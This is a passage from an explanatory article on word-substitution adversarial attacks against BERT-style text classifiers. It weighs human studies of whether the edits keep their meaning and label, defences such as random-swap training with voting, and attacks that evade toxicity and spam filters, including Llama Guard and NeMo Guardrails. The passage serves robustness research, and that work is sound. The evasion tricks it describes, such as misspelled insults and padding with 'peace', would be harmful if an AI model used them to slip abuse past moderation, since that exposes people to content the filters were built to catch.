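Valid swaps may also cluster in certain texts. Some texts contain a word with a close synonym that changes the model's prediction, while others are misclassified only after several poor substitutions. If swaps were valid 44% of the time in half the texts and 4% of the time in the other half, three-swap attacks would be valid 4.3% of the time instead of 1.4%.

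The estimate could therefore be too low or too high, and only ratings of whole texts can show which. In Tonni and colleagues' ratings, about 40% of TextFooler's edited reviews fell into the two categories closest to the original. Being close to the original is an easier standard to meet, but a tenfold gap suggests that requiring every swap to pass is much stricter than judging the whole text. The broader finding that most successful attacks contain at least one swap readers would reject is much better supported than the 96% to 99% figure.

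### A changed meaning and an unchanged label

The raters never labelled the texts, and an 11-word fragment would often have been too short to label. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, BERT-Attack changed "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it" at the end of an enthusiastic film review, and the prediction changed to negative. A careful reader might reject the swap, because "inordinately" means "excessively", but the review is still obviously positive, so the model made a real error.

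The 96% to 99% therefore estimates how often attacks fail to preserve meaning, and it can't serve as a rate of false positives. Garg and Ramakrishnan's check of BAE shows how much the two can differ. Their annotators gave the correct sentiment for 84% to 85% of texts with BAE's replacements, compared with 90% to 96% of the originals. The two studies used different versions of BAE and different texts, but annotators' accuracy fell by only 6 to 11 points under an attack whose successes were 99% invalid when judged on meaning.

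Asking the raters about labels would not have fixed the formula. A long review with nine altered words can keep its label even if several of the swaps are bad, so multiplying the probabilities for the individual swaps does not give the probability that the review keeps its label.

The choice between the two criteria decides whether BERT looks robust. On Yelp, TextFooler cut accuracy from 97.3% to 9.3%. If only 4% of its successes count as valid, the corrected accuracy is 94%. If 80% count, the corrected accuracy is 27%. Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators labelled about 80% of TextFooler's edits correctly.

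Later papers have not always distinguished between changing a model's prediction and doing so without changing the text's meaning. *Breaking BERT* (2025) cites Hauser and colleagues as showing that attacks on BERT are difficult. Three of the four attacks in that study changed at least 65% of the model's correct predictions, but it was difficult to do this while preserving the meaning. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) come closer to the study's original point when they report that the texts that fool models like BERT are mostly unnatural and do not appear in reality.

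### Training on random swaps, then voting

Hauser and colleagues also built a two-step defence, hoping to show that BERT fails on the attacked texts because it was never trained on anything like them.

During training, the program finds the 40% of words in each text that most affect the model's output, leaving out stop words. It replaces each with a random word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.5 to that of the original. It weights each candidate by 1 minus its similarity, which favours more distant words, as the attacks do. A candidate with a similarity of 0.6 is therefore four times as likely to be chosen as one with a similarity of 0.9. The program adds the altered text to the training batch with its original label.

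To classify a text, the program makes eight copies and replaces a random 40% of the words in each, again excluding stop words. It adds up the trained model's scores for each label across the copies and picks the label with the highest total.

For this test, the researchers required a word similarity of at least 0.5 in every attack, as TextFooler already did. This requirement alone cut PWWS's success rate on AG News from 65.0% to 16.4% and BERT-Attack's from 79.4% to 20.7%. BAE's success rate fell below 0.5% on both datasets, so they did not test the defence against BAE.

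| Model | Clean accuracy | TextFooler's success rate | PWWS's success rate | BERT-Attack's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, ordinary training | 94.6% | 85.0% | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| AG News, random swaps in training | 94.8% | 52.4% | 10.7% | 18.6% |
| AG News, random swaps and voting | 93.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| AG News, voting only | 87.9% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Yelp, ordinary training | 97.3% | 90.5% | 33.3% | 49.5% |
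| Yelp, random swaps in training | 97.1% | 29.8% | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Yelp, random swaps and voting | 96.6% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Yelp, voting only | 94.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

The full defence lowered clean accuracy by about 0.7 points on each dataset. Voting without the special training lowered it by 6.7 points on AG News and 2.8 on Yelp.

The success rates below 5% are for an attacker who doesn't know about the voting. The attacks searched for edits that fooled the model without voting, and the researchers then tested the finished texts with voting. They did not test an attacker who could query the whole system, though they expected it to remain hard to attack.

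Training with random swaps was also faster than a method that generates real attacks during training, taking five and a half hours on AG News instead of 160. On Yelp, adding 179,335 successful TextFooler attacks to the training data made BERT slightly more vulnerable, raising TextFooler's success rate from 90.5% to 95.1%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the model learns little from these examples because Yelp is so easy to attack.

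A change to TextFooler's sentence filter was almost as effective as the defence's training step, and it was more effective on AG News. When Hauser and colleagues compared each candidate with the original text instead of the latest version, at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate against ordinary BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Removing the sentence filter raised the rates only to 88.8% and 91.4%, so the usual filter blocked very little. With stricter thresholds of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, the rates were 7.5% and 11.1%.

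The researchers did not have readers rate the edits that passed these stricter filters. Among the 400 swaps that readers rated in context, validity rose with both similarity scores, but some valid swaps scored below the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 that Morris and colleagues had set from human ratings.

### Did the attacks succeed by feeding BERT poor data?

Hauser and colleagues write that the attacks succeed mainly by "feeding poor data to the model" and take their defence as further confirmation. Their word counts support part of this. The median word that TextFooler inserted into AG News stories appeared 18 times in the training set, while the median word it removed appeared 736 times. On Yelp, the figures were 19 and 4,240. It makes sense that a model would handle such rare words better after training on random swaps from the same source.

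Unfamiliar words do not explain BERT-Attack's results, however. The median word it inserted appeared 344 times in the AG News training set and 3,398 times in Yelp's, not far below the 585 and 4,521 for the words it removed. A rare word also doesn't make a text invalid. People use rare words too, and a classifier that labels a favourable review negative because of one has made a mistake. If a defence works against an attack, that is equally good evidence that the model had a real weakness and that training repaired it.

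The voting results suggest that the attacks caused real classifier errors. Even without the special training, voting restored the original label to about 88% of TextFooler's successes on AG News and 93% on Yelp. If the attack had removed most of the evidence for the original label, replacing another 40% of the words at random should rarely have brought that label back. More likely, the rest of the text still supported the original label, and the attack had found a combination of words that only just changed the model's prediction. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang et al., 2023) describes a similar contrast in BERT, which copes well with real-world noise but is easily fooled by a few chosen swaps.

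The training step may also add mislabelled examples, because the altered texts keep their original labels. TextFooler's swaps had to meet the same word-similarity threshold, and readers rejected about three quarters of them. The defence also favours distant neighbours and replaces up to 40% of the words. Hauser and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether such a text is still a valid input. The small loss of clean accuracy does not show that the model still responds to real changes of meaning, since ordinary test reviews contain no such edits. An antonym attack like the one Chen and colleagues used would test this directly.

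## Asking readers only for the label

The most direct test for false positives is to show people the edited text and ask them to classify it. Studies that did this got very different results, even for the same attack. One found that 43% of TextFooler's edits to short film reviews kept their label, while another found that 86% of its edits to review texts did. Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers asked the question and counted the answers.

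### What AdvGLUE's filters removed

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used readers' labels to build a test set called AdvGLUE. It adapts five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. One task is to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. The others involve pairs of texts, such as two questions that may be duplicates.

The researchers attacked BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models that predict together. An edit by one of the five word-level attacks had to pass four filters:

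1. It had to fool all three victim models.
2. It could change at most 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five Mechanical Turk workers had to give the edited text the same label.
4. That label had to be the original one.

Wang and colleagues do not give the total number of candidates. Dividing the number of finished examples by the share that passed gives an estimate of roughly 43,000 claimed successes from these five attacks, of which about 2,800 passed. The table shows the average outcomes per 100 claimed successes on SST-2. The TextBugger attack misspells important words.

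| Out of 100 claimed successes | TextFooler | TextBugger | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three models | 63.6 | 64.9 | 61.5 |
| Changed too many words | 11.1 | 22.4 | 16.0 |
| Fewer than four workers agreed | 10.6 | 2.3 | 8.1 |
| Workers agreed on a different label | 5.4 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Kept | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

The paper's abstract says that around 90% of the attacks' examples changed the meaning or misled annotators. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) repeats the figure in much the same words. But most of the 90% never reached an annotator, because the two automatic filters removed 78% of the claimed successes on SST-2 and between 77% and 85% on the other tasks. An edit can fail those filters without being a false positive, since a misspelling that fools BERT but not RoBERTa has still caused BERT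 to make a mistake.

Among the SST-2 edits that workers did read, nearly half passed. Another 36% failed because too few workers agreed, and 18% failed because at least four workers chose the opposite label. The 36% includes texts on which three workers chose the original label and two did not. A simple majority vote would count those texts as keeping their original label, so by that standard between 47% and 82% of the edits kept it.

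The overall figure also combines attacks with very different results. The filters removed about 90% of the edits from both TextFooler and TextBugger, but for different reasons. Of the edits that workers read, 78% of TextBugger's passed, but only 37% of TextFooler's did. Workers also agreed with each other much less about TextFooler's edits. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.20 for TextFooler, 0.50 for TextBugger and 0.74 for unedited sentences.

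The edits that workers read were not typical of all claimed successes. Each had to fool all three models, which probably raised the share of false positives, because an edit that reverses the sentiment should change every competent model's answer, while one that exploits a single model's quirk will often fail against the other two. The limit on changed words may have lowered that share.

A strict rule makes sense for a benchmark, which needs texts with a clear right answer, but it does not guarantee that an attack preserved the meaning. One question in the finished set was about which people you have never met had most "influenced" your life, and an attack changed that word to "infected". Workers still judged it a duplicate of a question about influence.

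### TCAB's ratings of sentiment and abuse

The label study in TCAB covered more attacks and did not filter the texts first. Asthana and colleagues randomly chose 30 edited texts for each combination of attack, victim model and dataset, or 15 where the texts were long IMDB reviews. They used three models, six datasets and twelve attacks, counting two versions of TextBugger separately. Workers saw only the edited text. A label counted as preserved only if the median of five ratings stayed on the original side of the scale, so the change from "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" acting should count as a lost label.

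The victim model made little difference to the share of labels kept, which was 69% for BERT and XLNet and 65% for RoBERTa. Averaged over all datasets, the share ranged only from 61% to 74% across attacks, but the attacks differed more on film reviews. The table shows six of the attacks. DeepWordBug misspells words, VIPER replaces letters with similar-looking ones, and PSO takes substitute words from HowNet.

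| Attack | SST-2 | IMDB | Climate tweets | Abusive tweets | Abusive Wikipedia comments | Abusive news-site comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31% | 45% | 48% | 78% | 79% | 74% |
| TextFooler | 43% | 41% | 54% | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| PSO | 52% | 49% | 52% | 81% | 73% | 78% |
| VIPER | 54% | 35% | 53% | 82% | 87% | 80% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 80% | 48% | 87% | 84% | 84% |
| TextBugger (TextAttack's version) | 67% | 56% | 54% | 79% | 89% | 85% |

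Each figure comes from about 90 texts, or 45 for IMDB, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The gap between DeepWordBug's 80% and TextFooler's 41% on IMDB is too large to be explained that way.

BAE's low score on SST-2 fits the examples that Asthana and colleagues printed. In a review saying that a film leaves viewers "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole", BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied", and XLNet correctly changed its prediction to positive. In another review, of a film that "never manages" to bring its ideas together, BAE changed "never" to "still". TextFooler changed "dissatisfied" in the first review to "incensed", a stronger complaint, and XLNet also predicted positive. TextFooler's edit kept the label, so in that sense it is a valid adversarial example.

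Abusive comments kept their label more often, probably because they tend to contain several insults. BAE replaced "moron" with the non-word "suke" in one Wikipedia comment, but the comment also calls its target a fool with no brain. Asthana and colleagues may also have raised these scores by attacking only toxic comments, since a careless worker who rated everything as toxic would have agreed with every original label.

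### Two studies that also tested unedited texts

The figures for misspelling attacks give reason to doubt that edits caused all the lost labels in TCAB. DeepWordBug changes a few letters, which should rarely reverse a review's sentiment, but 42% of its SST-2 edits counted as having lost their label. Asthana and colleagues did not report ratings of the unedited texts, so their figures cannot show how many would have failed before the attack.

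Xu and colleagues did include unedited texts in their 2020 comparison. They used automatic measures to compare six attacks on sentiment classifiers, then had people judge the best three. Two of these, HotFlip and TYC, use the victim model's internal calculations to choose new words. The third, their own, is a neural network trained to reproduce a text while changing the model's prediction. Workers saw 50 edited texts for each attack at each of two strengths and labelled them "positive", "negative" or "cannot tell", without seeing the originals.

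Readers gave the dataset's label to 86% of unedited Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, but to only 63% of unedited IMDB reviews of up to 400 words. Xu and colleagues suggest that film reviews contain more description, which can make the verdict harder to find. All three attacks preserved sentiment poorly on both datasets, and the researchers concluded that the attacks "cheat" by flipping the sentiment. For HotFlip and their own attack, agreement with the original label unexpectedly rose when the attack was stronger, though this could be chance because each setting had only 50 texts.

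*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports a larger survey, with 378 participants. They judged texts of at most 50 words, which nine attacks had edited to fool classifiers of film and business reviews. Each participant saw five edited and five unedited texts, one at a time, and had to label each one positive or negative. No participant saw two versions of the same text. Later, the participants compared other edited texts with their originals and rated whether the meaning had stayed the same, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

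| Attack | Original label given | Mean rating for meaning |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| All edited texts | 71.9% | 2.11 |
| Unedited texts | 88.8% | not applicable |

Readers generally gave the original label more often to texts from attacks with higher ratings for meaning. Kuleshov, another word-swapping attack, is the exception. It has the same meaning rating as PWWS, but readers gave its texts the original label 12 points more often. Texts with more changed words got lower ratings for meaning, but readers were no less likely to give them the original label.

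The difference from unedited texts was not statistically significant for TextFooler, Kuleshov, FGA and IGA, but these attacks may still have produced false positives. TextFooler's figure comes from 192 answers, so its 95% interval runs from about 80% to 90%.

All nine attacks predate the spread of chatbots. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later blog post about the survey, warns that large language models write fluent text that may look much less suspicious. But a fluent edit can still reverse a review's verdict.

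### Why the results for one attack differ so much

Four studies have asked readers to label TextFooler's edits to reviews.

| Study | Texts | How readers answered | Unclear texts | Original label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | MR film reviews | Chose a class | No separate category reported | 92% |
| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | Film and business reviews, up to 50 words | Positive or negative | Readers had to guess | 86% |
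| Asthana and colleagues | SST-2 film reviews | Scale from 1 to 5, median of five people | Counted as lost | 43% |
| Wang and colleagues | SST-2 film reviews that passed two automatic filters | Chose a class, four of five had to agree | Removed | 37% |

A classifier's estimated accuracy under attack depends heavily on the share of successful adversarial examples assumed to have kept their label. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 11.5%. The corrected accuracy is about 22% if 86% of the successful examples kept their label and about 54% if only 43% did.

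How researchers treat unclear texts can alone produce much of this difference. Suppose an attack edits 100 negative reviews, and 50 of the results are still clearly negative, 20 are positive and 30 are hard to call. If the researchers count the labels of unclear texts as lost, the attack preserved 50% of the labels. If readers must choose a label and split evenly on the unclear texts, the figure is 65%. If the researchers leave out the unclear texts, it is 71%.

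*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme real case. For one of several versions of an attack tested on Yelp reviews, readers agreed with the original sentiment in 12% of cases, disagreed in 8% and could not tell in 80%. The attack therefore preserved the label in 12% of all the texts, but in 60% of those with a clear sentiment. It would be just as accurate to report that the attack reversed only 8% of the labels.

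The same paper describes a way to produce fewer unclear texts. The attack had tended to produce texts that the victim model misclassified with high confidence. The researchers instead trained it to aim for a narrow error, such as 60% positive and 40% negative for an originally negative review. Agreement with the original sentiment rose from 12% to 46%. It rose to 64% when they also used counter-fitted word vectors, and to 68% when the attack copied most of the original words unchanged. The last version reversed only 2% of the labels, but readers still could not tell the sentiment of 30% of its texts.

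The form of the answer also changes what counts as a low score. If people clicked at random on TCAB's five-point scale, the median of five ratings would fall on the correct side of 3 about 32% of the time, while random answers to a question with two choices would be right 50% of the time. BAE's 31% on SST-2 in TCAB and its 55% in the survey of 378 people are therefore both close to chance.

The studies do not clearly show that longer texts keep their labels more easily, though they should, because they contain more evidence. In TCAB, the average was 52% for IMDB reviews, which average 231 words, and 51% for SST-2 sentences, which average 19. Long reviews may be harder to classify even before an attack, as Xu and colleagues' 63% for unedited reviews suggests. Workers may also have skimmed. Asthana and colleagues paid 20 cents for each IMDB review and aimed for at least $15 an hour, which allows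 at most 48 seconds to read and rate it.

Readers in these studies labelled the edited text without seeing the original. This suits a test of the label, because someone who had just read "amateurish" in the original could use it to interpret a garbled replacement. Readers need both texts to rate meaning, which partly explains why Hauser and colleagues' result, with 96% to 99% of attacks judged invalid, is so far from any of the label results.

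### Allowing for disagreement on unedited texts

Readers disagree with some of a dataset's labels even before an attack, so a study needs a baseline for how often similar readers give unedited texts the dataset's label.

Suppose readers give the dataset's label to 90 of 100 unedited reviews and 74 of 100 edited ones. It would be wrong to conclude that 26 of the edits are false positives. Two quite different attacks would both produce 74 matches:

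- One attack keeps the label of 80 texts and reverses the other 20. Readers match the dataset on 72 of the 80, and their usual 10% error rate leads them to give the old label to 2 of the 20.
- The other attack keeps the label of 60 texts and leaves 40 unclear. Readers match the dataset on 54 of the 60 and on 20 of the 40 by guessing.

The first attack has 20 false positives and the second has 40. More generally, let *b* be the baseline, *r* the rate for edited texts and *k* the share of edits that really keep the label. For a choice between two classes,

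*k* = (*r* + *b* − 1)/(2*b* − 1) if all the failed edits reverse the label, and

*k* = (*r* − 0.5)/(*b* − 0.5) if they all leave it unclear.

A mixture of the two cases gives a value in between. Dividing *r* by *b* is quicker but gives 82% here, which is too high in both cases because it ignores failed edits that readers give the old label.

Applied to the survey of 378 people, the formulas give these ranges:

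| Edited texts | Original label given | *k* if failed edits reverse the label | *k* if failed edits are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 78% | 56% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 96% | 93% |
| BAE or CLARE | 55.4% | 57% | 14% |

For TextFooler, the two assumptions make little difference. For the attack on BERT with the MR dataset, its corrected range gives an accuracy of 14% to 17%, compared with 22% from the uncorrected rate. For BAE and CLARE, the result depends almost entirely on what the failed edits look like, which a forced choice between "positive" and "negative" cannot show. Giving readers a "cannot tell" option would have narrowed the range.

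AdvGLUE's rule also rejects some unedited texts. Wang and colleagues tested their workers on 100 unedited examples from each task. On SST-2, individual workers gave the correct label 89.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least four of five workers would be right on about 91% of sentences, and the rule would reject the other 9%. On MNLI, where individual accuracy was 80.4%, it would reject about a quarter. These estimates are rough because errors cluster on difficult texts.

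TCAB lacks a baseline for unedited sentences, but they would presumably have kept at least 67% of their labels, as the best attack on SST-2 did. Adjusting TextFooler's 43% for the baseline would mean that between 43% (if the baseline was 100%) and about 64% (if it was 67%) of its edits kept their label. Even the higher figure is well below the survey's, so a low baseline alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

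A baseline from randomly chosen unedited test texts will tend to be too low, because an attack starts only from texts that the victim model classified correctly, which leaves out many ambiguous or mislabelled ones. The survey avoided this by taking its unedited texts from originals that attacks had successfully altered. The TextFooler paper compared readers' labels for each edited text with readers' labels for its original, so a wrong label in the dataset does not lower the attack's score. This may be one reason the paper's 92% is the highest of the four figures.

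## People writing the attacks themselves

Readers reject so many claimed successes that it may be impossible to fool a good classifier by swapping single words without also changing the correct answer. But people understand the words they replace, so they might choose better substitutes than a program does. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to attack a film-review classifier by hand, then had other people check the results.

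### Attacking 170 reviews by hand

The victim model was a RoBERTa classifier that labelled 93.8% of IMDB test reviews correctly. Each of 43 Mechanical Turk workers edited four reviews, and the researchers discarded two of the texts because of technical errors, leaving 170. Workers could replace words but not add or delete any, and the researchers told them to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each round of changes, a web page showed them the classifier's new prediction and confidence, and coloured the words that most affected the prediction. Workers had to try at least 15 rounds on each review.

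The crowdworkers had practised on easier tasks first. They changed the classifier's prediction on 86% of reviews when they could swap in any words they liked, and on 48.8% (83 of the 170) under the restrictions. Researchers with experience in language processing also tried the restricted task and succeeded less often than the crowdworkers.

Mozes and colleagues ran four automated attacks on the same reviews: TextFooler, BAE, a faster version of GeneticAttack, and SememePSO, which takes substitutes from HowNet. New readers then rated the sentiment of each text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), with three or four readers for a typical text. An edited text counted as keeping its sentiment if its average rating fell on the original side of 3. The last column is the product of the first two percentages, which is the real attack success rate.

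| Attacker | Changed the prediction | Share of those that kept the sentiment | Real attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |

Word-level attacks can therefore be valid, in the sense that the text keeps its label. TextFooler found a valid attack for about 157 of the 170 reviews, and people found one for about 48. The researchers left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, so the shares of attacks that keep their label would be somewhat lower if neutral texts counted as having lost it.

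TextFooler's 93% is more than twice the 41% that Asthana and colleagues reported for its edits to IMDB reviews. The scoring may explain part of the gap, since an average of several ratings is exactly 3 less often than a median is. The 93% figure is also better supported, because these readers rated the unedited reviews too, and their average ratings correlated at 0.89 with the dataset's labels.

One review recommends a film as a cure for insomnia and calls it one of the "dullest" the writer has seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which flipped the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. Someone judging that swap alone would reject it, but readers of the whole review, which still says the writer plans to finish a nap, gave it the lowest possible sentiment rating, 1.0. A worker also fooled the classifier by changing "dullest" to "simplest", along with several other words,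 and readers gave that version a sentiment rating of 1.4.

As these examples show, the experiment provides stronger evidence about labels than about meaning. The readers rated sentiment but did not compare each edit with its original, so it is unknown how many edits preserved the whole meaning.

### Why people reversed the sentiment more often

The workers' low score partly reflects which of their texts fooled the classifier. Of the edits that failed to change the prediction, 90% kept the sentiment, compared with 58% of those that succeeded. The researchers left neutral texts out of these shares. Assuming that including them would not have changed the shares, about 35 of the 83 successful edits reversed the sentiment, as did about 9 of the 87 unsuccessful ones.

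The workers had thus reversed the sentiment of about 44 reviews in all. The classifier changed its answer on roughly 80% of these, and on only 38% of the 126 reviews that kept their sentiment. Judged by the readers' labels, the classifier was right about 67% of the time, compared with 51% by the attack's own count. But 38% is still a high error rate for reviews whose sentiment people could recognise.

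Fatigue may have contributed to the reversals. The restricted task took an average of 111 minutes. The researchers had expected the work to take less than an hour and paid a flat $12.40.

On other measures, the human edits were much like the automated ones. For successful edits that kept their sentiment, the table gives the average loss of naturalness on a five-point scale, the share of words changed and the number of queries. The grammar column, measured with LanguageTool, covers all the edits.

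| Attacker | Loss of naturalness | More grammar errors than the original | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 34.7% | 7.5% | 10.9 |
| GeneticAttack | −0.16 | 37.1% | 6.9% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 0.67 | 56.5% | 8.4% | 515 |
| BAE | 0.20 | 92.4% | 4.0% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 0.17 | 22.4% | 5.4% | 140,956 |

None of the differences in naturalness between human and program attacks was statistically significant. People needed far fewer queries, which Mozes and colleagues consider the most useful result, but the count omits the queries used to choose the coloured words. The researchers chose them by replacing each word in the text in turn and recording the change in the classifier's confidence, which takes roughly one query per word. For a 200-word review, including these queries would bring the human total close to BAE's.

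A follow-up study of the edits that preserved sentiment suggests that the classifier's errors did not depend on unusual words. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) compared the log frequencies of the original and substitute words in the training data. Converted to ratios, the typical substitute in a successful human attack was about 1.6 times rarer than the word it replaced, while TextFooler's was about 12 times rarer. Hauser and colleagues had attributed the success of attacks mainly to poor input data, but here RoBERTa also failed on fairly ordinary words.

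### Why false positives do not prove robustness

Hauser and colleagues found that most attacks on BERT changed the meaning of the text, and concluded that BERT "is a lot more robust than research on attacks suggests". This is reasonable as a comparison with published figures, but a high false-positive rate shows only that the measurement was wrong, not that the classifier would withstand a valid attack.

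A classifier is robust on a text if its prediction stays correct under every permitted edit that preserves the label. A single valid adversarial example shows that the classifier is not robust on that text. A false positive doesn't show whether it is robust, because the edit should not have counted. TextFooler stops searching once the prediction changes, so after a false positive it never tries the remaining substitutes.

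In the human experiment, readers rejected about 35 of the workers' successes, while TextFooler failed to produce a valid edit for only about 13 of the 170 reviews. Even if all 13 were among the 35, TextFooler found a valid edit for at least 22 of the reviews whose human edit was rejected. It would be a mistake to count the classifier as robust on those reviews.

The same applies to a corrected accuracy, such as the 42% in the earlier example of 1,000 texts. The attack may have missed a valid edit for some of the texts whose edits the judges rejected, and for some of those it failed to change. Even if the judges assess the label correctly, the corrected figure is only an upper limit on the accuracy the classifier would keep against a perfect search.

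Attacks can miss a great many valid edits. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* by changing only how confident a classifier appeared. A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers divided all the scores by a small number before converting them, which pushed the top label's probability close to 100%. This cannot change which label scores highest, so every text that fooled the original classifier also fools the altered one.

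Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4% on short film reviews. TextFooler chooses its edits by how much they lower the classifier's confidence, but here the edits barely changed it. The search failed, and that failure accounts for the entire apparent gain. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the same difficulty with image classifiers, where stronger attacks had shown 18 proposed defences to be less robust than first reported.

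Recent attacks also cause many real errors, even after correcting for false positives. For *LBA*, the 2026 attack, ten volunteers labelled 50 edited texts from each of two datasets. The volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of the IMDB reviews and 70.4% of the shorter MR reviews. At the same query limits, the attack's success rates against BERT were 88.8% and 93.6%, so its real success rates were about 80% and 66%. It also succeeded against a version of GPT-4o on 72% of MR reviews, but that figure is uncorrected because the volunteers labelled only texts that had fooled BERT.

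Some newer models may withstand this kind of edit. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that synonym swaps and similar changes barely affect Jev, a model built to make calibrated decisions. The benchmark therefore tests Jev against attackers who write the material it has to judge. Robustness to one kind of edit is worth reporting, but it has to be measured from the model's answers to valid edits, not inferred from the number of invalid ones.

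### What a real attacker needs to keep

A spammer does not need to preserve the meaning of a particular message. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers trying to get past a filter mainly want to avoid detection and deliver the harmful content. They can make obvious changes to everything else. On this view, studies that set a high similarity threshold exclude attacks that would work in practice, and may underestimate the danger.

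In one of the researchers' examples, the PWWS attack edits an offensive tweet by replacing a swear word with "bally" and "place" with "topographic". Someone trying to evade a filter would more likely put a space inside the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end. The researchers built ROCKET, an attack that uses tricks of this sort. It misspells words and adds distracting ones, including up to 180 copies of "peace" for a toxic comment. A sentence encoder might well judge the result very different from the original, even though the insult is still there.

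The objection also changes which success rate matters. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who must preserve particular content, such as someone streaming a stolen boxing match, from one who only needs to deliver some payload. A spammer can write a new advertisement, so there may be no original text to compare it with. They can also discard failures and keep trying. ROCKET succeeded on 6.5% of messages in one spam dataset, but if 50 attempts each had an independent 6.5% chance, at least one would get through 97% of the time.

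Chen and colleagues treat preserving the harmful content as a first priority, alongside fooling the detector. To check this, three annotators compared 100 edited toxic comments per attack with the originals. They scored each comment 2 if the abuse was fully preserved, 1 if this was ambiguous and 0 if none remained.

| Attack | Success rate on hate-speech tweets | Mean score for preserving abuse (0 to 2) |
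|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 0.35 |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 0.69 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 1.98 |

BERT-Attack's mean of 0.35 implies that at least 65% of its edits scored 0. The annotated sample included Wikipedia comments as well as tweets, but if the same held for the tweets alone, BERT-Attack's real success rate would be at most 20%, while ROCKET's would still be about 71%. Dropping the similarity requirement therefore makes the filter look weaker against ROCKET, but checking for abuse removes most of BERT-Attack's claimed successes.

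An edit that removes the abuse is a false positive for both the attacker and the filter. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle, which an attack changed to "capable geeks". A moderation filter that accepts the new comment has made no mistake, and the attacker has failed to publish the insult. Similarly, a filter is right to let through a fraudulent email that an edit has turned into a harmless note.

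The two standards can differ when the text keeps its label but no longer serves the attacker's purpose. If an attack misspells the web address in an advertisement, for example, readers would still call the message spam. A filter that accepts it has therefore made an error, although the spammer gains nothing.

Zhu and colleagues applied this kind of check to about 937,000 outputs from 25 attack set-ups. Annotators found that 88.5% of a sample was still toxic. Automatic filters for duplicates, grammar, naturalness and toxicity cut the collection to about 265,000 texts, and 94.2% of a new sample was toxic. Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta, failed to flag 77% of the texts derived from Wikipedia comments. If 94.2% of those texts are also toxic, at least 71% of them are toxic texts it missed, even if it was right about every non-toxic one. It may also have missed some of the original comments,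 so the edits did not necessarily cause all of these errors.

The remaining false positives matter more for a filter that misses few texts. NeMo Guardrails, which used GPT-3.5 in this test, missed 8.9% of the same texts. About 5.8% of the collection is non-toxic, which could account for nearly two thirds of those apparent misses.

Later work has not always included such checks. *Q-FAKER* (2025) tested its attack on the security datasets that Chen and colleagues released, but assessed the quality of its edits by sentence similarity, fluency and grammar, none of which measures whether an abusive comment is still abusive. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) reports that most studies of text attacks still define success as misclassification and give little attention to whether people can recognise the harmful intent.

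## Two replacements for the similarity filter

People can judge an attack's finished edits, but the attack tries too many candidates for people to judge them all, so it needs an automatic filter. According to *LBA*, TextFooler queries the victim model about 110 times for a one-sentence film review and more than 700 times for a long one. Two groups of researchers tried to build a filter that detects changes of meaning better than the usual sentence encoders do. One combined several text classifiers into a new encoder. The other trained a small language model to read both versions of a text and score how well the edit kept the meaning.

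### An encoder made of classifiers

In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) traced the usual encoders' weakness to their training, which relies heavily on predicting text from its context and so produces similar vectors for words with opposite meanings. They proposed training on labelled examples instead. A sentiment classifier has to distinguish "good" from "bad", so the vectors it computes for the two words should differ.

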